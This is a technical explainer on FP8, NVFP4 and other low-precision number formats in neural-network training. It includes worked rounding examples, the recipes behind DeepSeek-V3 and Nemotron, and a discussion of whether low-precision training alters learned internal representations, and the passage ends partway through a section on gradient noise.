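# FP8 and other low-precision number formats in neural-network training, and their effects on learned internal representations

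## Number formats and internal representations

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation in which each value uses a fixed number of bits. Numbers with fewer bits take fewer resources to store, move and multiply, but they are less precise. Developers long trained networks with 32-bit numbers and later moved most of the work to 16 bits. They now train many large language models with 8-bit numbers, and some with 4-bit numbers, in the matrix multiplications that take up most of the computation. Low-precision training rounds some of a network's numbers to a small format while the network is learning.

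*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022), a joint proposal from researchers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defined the two 8-bit formats known as FP8. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek writes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that no open-source large model had used FP8 in training before DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept a few sensitive operations in wider formats. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (September 2025) describes FP8 training as widely adopted. It also reports on a 12-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly in a 4-bit format, NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model ten times that size, which NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens in the same format.

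Researchers usually check such a run by comparing its loss (average prediction error) and benchmark scores with those of a 16-bit run. Whether the two networks learn the same internal representations is a separate question, and answering it requires some background on both number formats and representations.

### How a floating-point number works

A floating-point number consists of one sign bit, E exponent bits and M mantissa bits. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, give the standard rule for reading them. If e and m are the whole numbers in the exponent and mantissa fields, then

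value = ± 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m / 2^M), with bias = 2^(E − 1) − 1.

The exponent selects an interval between two consecutive powers of two, and an M-bit mantissa selects one of 2^M evenly spaced points inside that interval. With three mantissa bits, there are eight points between 1 and 2, spaced 0.125 apart, and eight between 128 and 256, spaced 16 apart. The gaps grow with the numbers, so the rounding error stays roughly constant as a fraction of the number.

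A format's range runs from its smallest positive value to its largest and depends mainly on the exponent bits. A number above the largest value overflows. It becomes infinity or, as is usual with FP8, software sets it to the largest value. A number too close to zero underflows and becomes zero. Just above zero are a few evenly spaced "subnormal" values, which are calculated without the 1 in the formula.

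| Format | Bits (sign / exponent / mantissa) | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 (1 / 8 / 23) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 16 (1 / 5 / 10) | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.049% |
| BF16 | 16 (1 / 8 / 7) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.39% |
| E4M3 | 8 (1 / 4 / 3) | 448 | 0.00195 (2⁻⁹) | 5.9% |
| E5M2 | 8 (1 / 5 / 2) | 57,344 | 0.0000153 (2⁻¹⁶) | 11% |
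| E2M1 | 4 (1 / 2 / 1) | 6 | 0.5 | 20% |

The smallest values in the table are subnormals. The last column excludes them and assumes rounding to the nearest value. The largest relative error is then 1 / (2^(M+1) + 1), which occurs when a number is halfway between a power of two and the next representable value above it. In the subnormal range, the relative error can reach 100%, when a number rounds to zero.

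Floating-point formats normally reserve the highest exponent for infinities and error codes. In E4M3, Micikevicius and colleagues dropped the infinities and kept only one error code for each sign, which raised the largest value from 240 to 448. E4M3 still has only 253 distinct values, and E2M1 has fifteen: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and the negatives.

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps all eight exponent bits of FP32 and so almost all of FP32's range. *BAPS* (2026) gives this range as the reason developers prefer BF16 for training. BF16 has fewer bits left for precision, so its rounding error is eight times that of FP16.

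The number 0.3 equals 1.2 × 2⁻². In E4M3, the factor before the power of two has steps of 1/8, so 1.2 rounds to 1.25 and 0.3 becomes 0.3125, which is 4.2% too high. Every number between roughly 0.297 and 0.328 also becomes 0.3125, so these numbers are indistinguishable after rounding. BF16 has steps of 1/128, so 1.2 rounds to 1.203125 and 0.3 becomes about 0.3008, which is 0.26% too high. Without a scale factor, E2M1 rounds 0.3 to 0.5.

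Coarse spacing between representable values can do damage even in 16-bit formats. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an example in Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose logits (the raw scores it gives to candidate next tokens) lie near 1000. Neighbouring BF16 values are 4 apart just below 1024 and 8 apart just above it, so tokens with clearly different scores can round to the same value. Running the finished model in BF16 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error). Rounding only the weights to BF16 and doing the arithmetic in FP32 gave a loss of 4.56, which indicates that the damage came from insufficient precision in the outputs rather than the weights.

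*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives an example of overflow. NVFP4 stores numbers in E2M1, which ranges only from −6 to 6, and multiplies each block of 16 by a shared E4M3 scale factor. A single weight can therefore reach 6 × 448 = 2,688. NVIDIA found that converting such weights directly to plain E4M3 severely reduced the model's accuracy, because the large ones exceeded that format's maximum of 448.

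### Integer formats

Integer formats such as int8 space their levels evenly. Suppose the largest number in a tensor (an array of numbers) is 100, and the software scales the tensor so that 100 becomes the top level, 127. The levels are then about 0.79 apart, and 0.3 rounds to zero. E4M3, scaled so that 100 becomes 448, stores the same 0.3 as about 0.307. Floating-point formats can handle a mix of large and small numbers, while integer formats work well when all the numbers under one scale factor are similar in size.

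Two results on BERT-Base, an older language model, support this. In both, the model was rounded only after training. Micikevicius and colleagues used one scale factor for each activation tensor. The model's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 88.19 to 76.89 in int8, but only to 88.09 in E4M3. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, gave every block of 32 numbers its own scale. Their int8 version scored 88.58 against a baseline of 88.63, slightly above their E4M3 version at 88.47. The weakness of int8 therefore comes less from its evenly spaced levels than from how many numbers share one scale.

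*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained in int8, an exception to the 2023 claim by Blake and colleagues that training requires floating-point formats. The model's loss drifted slowly away from that of a BF16 run with the same architecture and recipe, and the difference was about 0.2 nats after 400 billion tokens. The two runs also used different software, so the format may not account for all of the drift.

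### Rounding during training and rounding afterwards

The effect of rounding on a network's internal representations depends heavily on when it happens. Post-training quantization rounds the weights, and sometimes the activations, of a finished model. Training has already determined what the network represents, so rounding can only make those representations less precise. Low-precision training introduces rounding errors at every step. The network can adapt to these errors, but they can also lead it to a different solution.

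Blake and colleagues use "training in FP8" to mean that the inputs of matrix multiplications are in FP8, while the outputs and most other operations stay in wider formats. Developers also keep a higher-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights, and apply the updates to it.

The same number format can give quite different results depending on the procedure. Rouhani and colleagues took DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier with 72.16% accuracy in FP32, and rounded its weights and activations to blocks of E2M1 numbers, which reduced accuracy to 56.72%. Accuracy was 64.76% when an algorithm used a little data to correct the rounding errors, and 66.41% after a few epochs of further training with the forward computation in the 4-bit format. They treat training in 4 bits from scratch as a fourth setting, which these figures do not cover.

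The term "FP8" is used loosely, which makes the literature harder to read. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning for language models, warns that it can refer to rounding the weights when a model loads, rounding only while the model generates its practice answers, compressing the cache of attention data, or doing the multiplications in FP8. A result about one of these does not carry over to the others.

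The format of a released file does not indicate the format used in training. NVIDIA offers Nemotron 3 Super in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, but all three versions come from the same NVFP4 pretraining. The successor described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) started from that base model. NVIDIA rounded the successor to NVFP4 after training, used some further distillation to recover accuracy, and reports that it kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. This figure measures only the effect of the last rounding, because the BF16 version also came from NVFP4 pretraining.

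A model trained in FP8 can be tested in FP8 or in another format. *CurveFP* (2026) separates the effect of the learned weights from that of the run-time arithmetic. It compares matched language models of 128 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, three in BF16 and three in FP8. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, averaged 22.49 for the BF16 models. The FP8 models averaged 22.62 when they ran in FP8 and 22.54 when the same weights ran in BF16, so about 60% of the gap came from the arithmetic at test time. The remaining 0.05 comes from the weights, but it is only suggestive because each average has an uncertainty of about 0.02.

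### What could change inside the network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, each token has a vector of activations that passes through every layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and often study it to learn what language models represent.

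FP8 training usually doesn't convert the residual stream itself to FP8. In the scheme of Rouhani and colleagues, for instance, additions to the stream happen in BF16 or FP32, and only the inputs to matrix multiplications are cast to the low-precision format. Micikevicius and colleagues also tried casting the residual connections, in a language model of 1.3 billion parameters that had already been trained in BF16. Casting only the multiplication inputs to E4M3 could match the original perplexity of 10.19. Casting the residual connections as well raised it to 12.59 when all tensors shared one fixed scaling, and they conclude that some networks need a separate scale factor for each tensor. Rounding in FP8 training thus affects the residual stream mostly indirectly, through what the layers compute from rounded inputs and through the resulting weights.

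A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the gender of a word or a curve in an image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space. Two features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ then produce the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The directions need not line up with single coordinates. Researchers call a basis privileged when something makes its coordinates special.

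A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, because each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of several others. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare enough that the extra features are worth having.

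Elhage and colleagues showed superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m < n dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. When the features are nearly always present, the network stores the m most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, it stores more than m of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements. Superposition does not appear without the ReLU, because the ReLU and a negative bias b together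 filter out small interference.

The simplest reason to suspect that number formats matter for features is that superposition depends on telling real signals apart from small errors, and rounding adds more small errors to the same vectors. The toy models do not show how large these rounding errors are relative to the interference between features, or whether training compensates for them.

No one has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers commonly look for candidates with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list, with a penalty or limit that keeps most of the weights at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a direction is active and try to work out what it represents. Because SAE training also has a random start,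 two SAEs trained on the same network may learn different lists.

### The question

The effect of number format on internal structure can be tested by comparing an FP8 model with a BF16 model that has the same architecture, data and training settings. Two BF16 models trained with different random seeds also differ internally, because the seed fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the data. If the FP8 model is no further from a BF16 model on some measure than two BF16 models are from each other, that measure shows no effect of the format.

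Two runs with the same seed can still differ slightly, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 1 is lost to rounding, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Some processors add partial results in whatever order they arrive, and that order can change between runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek rewrote parts of its software to prevent this.

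Matching loss curves do not establish whether FP8 and BF16 training produce the same internal representations. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports nearly identical FP8 and BF16 loss curves when a 1.5-billion-parameter model is trained on a further 160 billion tokens, and presents this as strong evidence that FP8 leaves the learning dynamics unchanged. That conclusion is reasonable for the loss. But Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Models that behave the same can therefore differ internally, though a difference in coordinates alone may mean nothing. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) calls for rigorous analysis of whether new FP8 schemes are truly equivalent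 to BF16 training, and warns against schemes that fit only familiar architectures and settings.

The early FP8 results also show how seed noise can hide a small effect in any single pair of runs. Micikevicius and colleagues, who simulated FP8 on higher-precision hardware, compared 23 image, translation and language models with 16-bit versions. They judged nearly all the differences to be within run-to-run variation, and individually they are. But the FP8 version did slightly worse in 21 of the 23 pairs, including all five GPT models from 126 million to 175 billion parameters. Noise alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

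Training in 4 bits clearly increases loss. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model ended with a loss slightly more than 1.5% higher than that of the same model trained in FP8, though the two scored 62.58% and 62.62%, respectively, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) reduced the loss gap relative to BF16 to less than 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter model, both after a trillion tokens. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's earlier recipe, and the improvements exceeded the variation among three repeated runs. The ranking of the recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short comparisons can be misleading.

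*Nemotron 3 Super* gives more direct evidence of internal differences than a comparison of losses does. It compares identical models of a smaller design, trained for a trillion tokens in BF16 and in NVFP4. The NVFP4 run had about three times as many weight gradients (the values used to update each weight) at exactly zero, because tiny gradients that survived in BF16 had underflowed. In the large NVFP4 model, these zeros seemed to accompany a pattern in which the weights of whole channels in some layers shrank towards zero. But the smaller design showed a similar pattern, and a similar number of zeros, after ordinary BF16 training on ten trillion tokens or more. The 4-bit format may therefore have brought the network early to a state it was heading for anyway, rather than made it learn something different.

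## How a training step in FP8 works

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is in its linear layers, which multiply activations by a matrix of weights. FP8 training rounds the numbers used in these multiplications. In each training step, a forward pass computes the predictions and the loss, a backward pass computes how the loss depends on each weight, and an optimizer update changes the weights. Both passes use rounded numbers in every FP8 layer, while the update uses more precise ones.

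### The forward pass through one layer

The activations and weights start out in a wider format, usually BF16. Their values may be far too small or too large for FP8, so the software first finds the largest absolute value in each tensor and calculates a scale factor,

s = 448 / max |x|,

where 448 is the largest number that E4M3 can represent. Multiplying the tensor by s stretches or shrinks its values to fill the format's range.

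For example, a layer might have two inputs and one output, with activations 2.0 and 0.3 and weights 0.1 and 0.03. The correct output is then 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.209.

1. Scale: the factors are 448 / 2.0 = 224 for the activations and 448 / 0.1 = 4,480 for the weights. The activations become 448 and 67.2, and the weights become 448 and 134.4.
2. Cast to FP8: 448 is already an E4M3 value. The neighbours of 67.2 are 64 and 72, so it becomes 64. The neighbours of 134.4 are 128 and 144, so it becomes 128.
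3. Multiply and accumulate: 448 × 448 + 64 × 128 = 208,896. This is far beyond the range of FP8, so the processor keeps the running sum in a wider format.
4. Rescale: dividing by 224 × 4,480 gives 0.2082, which the layer passes on in BF16 or FP32.

The smaller product is 9% too low because both of its factors rounded down. The output is only 0.4% too low because the larger product makes up most of it. A real layer adds up thousands of products, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

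The accumulation in step 3 can add its own errors. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, NVIDIA's H800 processors kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products. In a test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums into FP32 after every 128 terms. Two models trained "in FP8" can thus differ in how precisely the hardware added the same rounded numbers.

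Developers also choose when to measure the maximum. Some systems estimate it from the maxima of earlier steps, which avoids an extra pass over the data, but the estimate can be too low when values suddenly grow. DeepSeek instead measured the current maximum each time.

### The backward pass and the update

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. Each layer receives δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and uses it in two further multiplications. One gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the previous layer needs. The other gives the gradient for the layer's own weights. Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, write the three multiplications roughly as follows, with Q for scaling and rounding, W for the weights and a for the incoming activations:

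- Forward: output = Q(W) Q(a)
- Backward: input gradient = Q(Wᵀ) Q(δ)
- Update: weight gradient = Q(δ) Q(aᵀ)

Rounding therefore occurs in six places per layer. The rounding function Q has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would stop all learning, so the backward pass treats Q as if it had left the numbers unchanged.

The optimizer then turns the weight gradients into updates. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. The optimizer applies the updates to the master weights, typically stored in FP32, and the next training step makes a new FP8 copy from them. A typical update is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP8 values, so it would often be lost to rounding if added directly to an FP8 weight. In the master copy, many small updates can add up until the weight rounds to the next FP8 value.

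### Which numbers stay in BF16 or FP32

Developers differ in the details, but the recipes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* divide the work in much the same way:

| Numbers | Format |
|---|---|
| Weights, activations and gradients entering most linear layers | FP8 (or NVFP4) |
| Outputs of linear layers | BF16 or FP32 |
| Embeddings, output head, normalization, attention scores | BF16 or FP32 |
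| Master weights and accumulated weight gradients | FP32 |
| Adam's running averages | FP32 or BF16 |

The residual stream normally stays in a wide format too, so activations recorded from it in an FP8-trained model are not usually FP8 numbers. The FP8 values exist only briefly at the input to a linear layer, usually after a normalization step has rescaled the vector. A histogram of the residual stream therefore shouldn't show the coarse FP8 grid, and researchers can't infer from its absence whether rounding affected what the model learned.

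DeepSeek also used small formats in a few other places. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. DeepSeek sent activations to the experts in FP8 but returned the results in BF16. It also stored some layer inputs in small formats between the forward and backward passes, including a custom 12-bit format for the inputs to the layer after attention.

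If a researcher runs the finished model entirely in BF16, no activation is rounded to FP8. NVIDIA tested its 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model this way, so the model's benchmark scores reflect only the learned weights.

### One scale factor for a tensor or one for each block

The simplest method uses one scale factor for a whole tensor, which works badly if a few values are much larger than the rest. Suppose the largest value in an activation tensor is 3,000 and another value is 0.006. The scale factor is 448 / 3,000 ≈ 0.149, so 0.006 becomes 0.0009. This rounds to zero because it is less than half the smallest positive E4M3 value, 0.00195.

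Now suppose 0.006 belongs to a block with its own scale factor, and the largest value in that block is 0.05. The factor is 448 / 0.05 = 8,960, and 0.006 becomes 53.76. The nearest E4M3 value is 52, which corresponds to about 0.0058 after rescaling, an error of about 3%.

Giving the block its own scaling factor also helps its other values. The shared factor leaves them only nine levels between −0.05 and 0.05, about 0.013 apart, while a separate factor lets the block use the entire E4M3 range.

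DeepSeek gave each token's activations one scale factor per group of 128 channels (coordinates), and gave the weights one per 128 × 128 block. An outlier activation can then harm only the other 127 values in its group. The processor can add products directly only if they share scale factors, so DeepSeek's software rescaled the partial sum at the end of each group. The software was already moving the sums to FP32 after every 128 terms, so it could rescale them in the same step.

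The activations need a different grouping in the backward pass, because the forward multiplication sums over channels while the weight-gradient multiplication sums over tokens. The software must regroup them into columns of 128 tokens and round them differently. DeepSeek tried to avoid this by using square blocks for the gradients too, but a model with about 16 billion parameters diverged (its training broke down) in a run of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ so much in size between tokens that a few tokens set the scale for a whole square block.

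### The first FP8 recipes

Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. They used one scale factor per tensor and kept all the training settings of the 16-bit runs. FP16 training commonly skips a weight update when a number overflows, but overflow is much more frequent in FP8, so they set overflowing numbers to the largest representable value instead. Three-quarters of the way through training, their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 6.68 in FP8 and 6.65 in BF16. They identified MobileNet v2 as the only image model whose accuracy fell by more than the variation between runs, from 71.65% to 71.04%.

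These experiments rounded only the inputs of the multiplications. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended FP8 to the gradients that processors exchange and to part of the optimizer. Ordinary mixed-precision training with Adam needs 16 bytes per parameter, four each for the master weight, the gradient, the running average of the gradient and the running average of its square. Their version needs six, with one byte each for the gradient and its running average and two each for the master weight and the running average of the squared gradient.

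In tests on a 125-million-parameter model, storing the master weights in FP8 raised the loss, while FP16 master weights with a scale factor did as well as FP32. BF16 master weights did slightly worse than FP16, presumably because BF16 has fewer mantissa bits. Training diverged when the average of the squared gradients was stored in FP8, because squaring small gradients produces values that underflow.

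Peng and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in both formats. The loss curves nearly coincided. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 58.0 for FP8 and 58.4 for BF16 at the smaller size, and 60.4 and 61.0 at the larger. FP8 scored lower in eleven of the eighteen comparisons across both sizes and higher in six. With one run per format, these results are compatible with either no difference or a small loss of quality.

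*FP8-LM: Training FP8 Large Language Models* reports a 75% speed-up for a 175-billion-parameter model. Much of it came from using the memory FP8 freed to process larger batches on each processor. With the batch size per processor unchanged, the speed-up was 21%.

### DeepSeek-V3 and later FP8 recipes

DeepSeek-V3 combined block scaling with more precise accumulation and used E4M3 for the gradients too. E4M3 has less range than E5M2, but scaling small blocks separately reduces the range needed. According to *To FP8 and Back Again*, no earlier scheme had used groups as small as 128 or used E4M3 in the backward pass. The paper takes DeepSeek's custom software as a sign that the earlier schemes had not been stable enough to save money. This evidence is indirect, because a company might also choose a finer scheme as a safety margin on an expensive run.

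DeepSeek tested its FP8 method against BF16 on two models smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. In both, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers well within the normal randomness of training. These two comparisons are the evidence that FP8 did little harm to DeepSeek-V3's training.

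*A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* uses a similar scheme, with E4M3 in both the forward and backward passes. Each block of weights shares a scale factor, as does each smaller group of activations, and all scale factors are powers of two. The 160-billion-token runs started from two finished models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models had already learned most of their features before FP8 training began, so the runs are a weak test of whether FP8 changes which features a model learns.

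The recipe's benchmark comparison with BF16 comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned two mathematical versions of Qwen2.5. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model after the second stage of fine-tuning were as follows:

| Benchmark | BF16 | FP8, power-of-two scales | FP8, FP32 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 50.00 | 49.79 | 46.46 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.48 | 59.69 | 57.92 |
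| GPQA (science) | 48.36 | 46.78 | 45.39 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 35.22 | 36.21 | 35.87 |

On both AIME tests, the two FP8 versions differ more from each other than the better one differs from BF16. Rounding error alone can't easily explain why the version with more precise scale factors did worse on all four benchmarks. The researchers see an advantage in power-of-two scales, but noise could account for much of the pattern. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both FP8 versions scored higher than BF16 on all four benchmarks.

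### Training in 4 bits

E2M1 has only fifteen values, so 4-bit training needs smaller blocks and more safeguards. Chmiel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with all six inputs in NVFP4. They simulated the format on Intel processors, so they could not measure any speed-up. In trials on a 350-million-parameter model, smaller blocks generally gave a lower loss, but going below 16 numbers per block helped little. The format of the scale factors mattered more. E4M3 was among the best formats, while a format with a single exponent bit made training diverge.

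The 4-bit model had a perplexity of 6.50 on Wikipedia text, compared with 6.29 for the BF16 model, and an average accuracy of 57.4% on six tasks, compared with 57.9%. Training then continued for 20 billion more tokens, with the forward pass still in 4 bits but the backward pass in BF16. The 4-bit model's perplexity fell to 6.24, close to the 6.21 of a BF16 model after the same number of tokens, and its average accuracy rose to 58.8%, compared with 58.0% for the BF16 model.

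NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model needed four safeguards, which *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes:

- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16. Training diverged when every linear layer was in 4 bits.
- Gradients use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average.
- Weights share scale factors in square blocks of 16 × 16. With ordinary rows of 16, the forward and backward passes would group the same weights differently and round them to different values. The gradient would then belong to a slightly different function from the one that the forward pass computed.
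- A Hadamard rotation spreads out large values before rounding in the weight-gradient multiplication.

NVIDIA removed the safeguards one at a time from a run that had reached 3.43 trillion tokens, first by using fewer BF16 layers. The loss got worse each time.

#### Hadamard rotation

A Hadamard matrix consists of 1s and −1s, arranged so that its rows are at right angles to each other. Dividing it by the square root of its size gives a matrix H that preserves lengths and angles. H times its transpose is the identity matrix, so

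(AH)(HᵀB) = AB.

The software can therefore rotate both inputs of a multiplication before rounding them, and the result changes only through the rounding errors.

Consider a block of sixteen numbers, one of which is 40 and the rest 1. NVFP4 scales the block so that 40 becomes 6, the largest E2M1 value. Each 1 becomes 0.15, which rounds to zero, so the block loses all fifteen small numbers. A 16 × 16 Hadamard rotation turns the block into one value of (40 + 15) / 4 = 13.75 and fifteen values of (40 − 1) / 4 = 9.75. These are similar enough to share a scale factor. If 13.75 becomes 6, then 9.75 becomes about 4.25 and rounds to 4. Rescaling and undoing the rotation gives 37.8 for the large number and 1.15 for each of the small ones. (This leaves out the rounding of the scale factor itself.)

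The rotation preserves the small numbers, but the large one, which was exact without it, is now about 5% too low. NVIDIA found a similar trade-off in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Rotating the inputs to the weight-gradient multiplication lowered the loss, but rotating the inputs to either of the other two multiplications raised it. NVIDIA therefore rotates only the weight-gradient inputs, after flipping some signs at random so that a regular pattern in the data cannot line up with the rotation matrix.

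The Hadamard rotation mixes numbers along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. The weight-gradient multiplication sums over tokens, so the rotation mixes the values of one coordinate across sixteen tokens, but doesn't mix the coordinates within any one token's activation vector. In the forward pass, NVIDIA's models still round activations in their original coordinates. If rounding gives individual coordinates a special role in the model's internal representations, this kind of rotation does not obviously prevent it.

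#### The remaining gap

The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training, then the gap widened to just over 1.5% near the end, when the learning rate (the size of the update steps) fell. The 4-bit model scored 3.2 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.9 points lower on the average of two programming tests. NVIDIA suspects that the programming result is partly noise.

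Switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced the loss gap to about 0.5%. Switching only the backward pass gave no such improvement, so most of the gap comes from rounding in the forward pass, at least in this model. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more precise arithmetic and how much from further learning, because the weights kept changing for 1.8 trillion tokens after the switch.

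The loss gap may shrink in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of less than 0.6% between NVFP4 and BF16 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 billion parameters per token, and a larger gap for one that uses 3 billion. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but the paper also cites earlier work with the same finding.

### Which models use FP8 or NVFP4

Chmiel and colleagues described FP8 training in 2025 as quickly becoming the new standard for large models. Developers don't always publish the format of their training runs, so such claims are hard to check. The following are examples of models whose pretraining format is public:

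| Model | Parameters | Pretraining format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | FP8 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | BF16 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | NVFP4 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | NVFP4 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a smaller developer's model that was trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16 for the rest of its 6-trillion-token schedule. Unlike NVIDIA's models, it did not keep its first or last layers in a wider format. Its different architecture may be why it could do without this safeguard. Training was about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. NVIDIA's chips can multiply NVFP4 numbers four to six times as fast as BF16 numbers, so much of the training time was evidently spent on work that NVFP4 does not speed up.

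A label such as "NVFP4" also covers a mixture of formats. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists BF16 for the embeddings, the attention projections and the last 15% of the network, and an 8-bit format for the outputs of another type of layer. Any effects of 4-bit training in this model are therefore likely to vary with depth and layer type.

Nemotron 3 Ultra has no full-size BF16 version for comparison, so NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of these copies. By the end, the gap was 0.33% for the first copy, 0.34% for the second and 0.03% for the third. The third figure is misleading because the gap shrank as both the 4-bit run and the BF16 copy were becoming unstable. Since all three copies inherited their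 weights from 4-bit training, they can show how much loss BF16 recovers within 74 billion tokens, but not what the model would have learned in BF16 from the start.

### Why a matching loss can hide internal differences

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a feature that rarely matters has almost no influence on it. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 nats per token, and losing one of its features would raise the loss by 1 nat on one token in 10,000. The average loss would rise by 0.0001 nats, or 0.005%. The 0.25% margin in DeepSeek's comparison is 50 times as large, so dozens of such features could disappear without pushing the loss outside it. A model could also lose some features and gain others, with no net effect on the loss.

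Benchmarks have the same weakness. They test a limited set of skills, and scores can change by several points for reasons unrelated to the model's internal representations.

Rounding noise in the forward pass can worsen predictions even when the weights encode the same features, so a gap in loss does not prove that the features differ. Rounding can also affect internal measurements. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that NVIDIA found extra zero weight gradients under NVFP4, and that the number of zeros returned to the BF16 level when a partly trained 4-bit model was switched back to BF16. The extra zeros were thus mostly a product of the 4-bit arithmetic at the time of measurement, and they do not by themselves show that the model had learned different weights.

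## How rounding affects learning: noise, lost updates and capacity

Rounding during training can have a lasting effect on a network only by changing its weights. It can distort the gradients that set the direction of each update, cancel updates that are too small for the format, or limit how much information the weights hold. Researchers have measured each of these effects, but nearly always through the loss, so any conclusion about features drawn from their results is an inference.

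### Rounding as gradient noise

Gradients are noisy even at full precision because each training step uses only a small sample of the data. These sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel out. Rounding errors may cancel too, but they may also be biased, repeatedly pushing the same weights in the same direction.

Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters for *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. They simulated microscaling formats, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale factor. Every BF16 run converged, but some of the larger and longer runs with E5M2 in both the forward and backward passes broke down and never recovered. The loss jumped suddenly, but the gradients had been growing for some time, which suggested a systematic error.

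Su and colleagues describe this error as multiplicative noise. If ḡ is the exact gradient and g̃ is the low-precision gradient, then

g̃ = (1 + ζ) ḡ,

where ζ is a matrix that can depend on the data and the weights. Nobody can observe ζ directly. Its operator norm ‖ζ‖, the most by which it can stretch any vector, must however be at least ‖g̃ − ḡ‖ / ‖ḡ‖, which is measurable.

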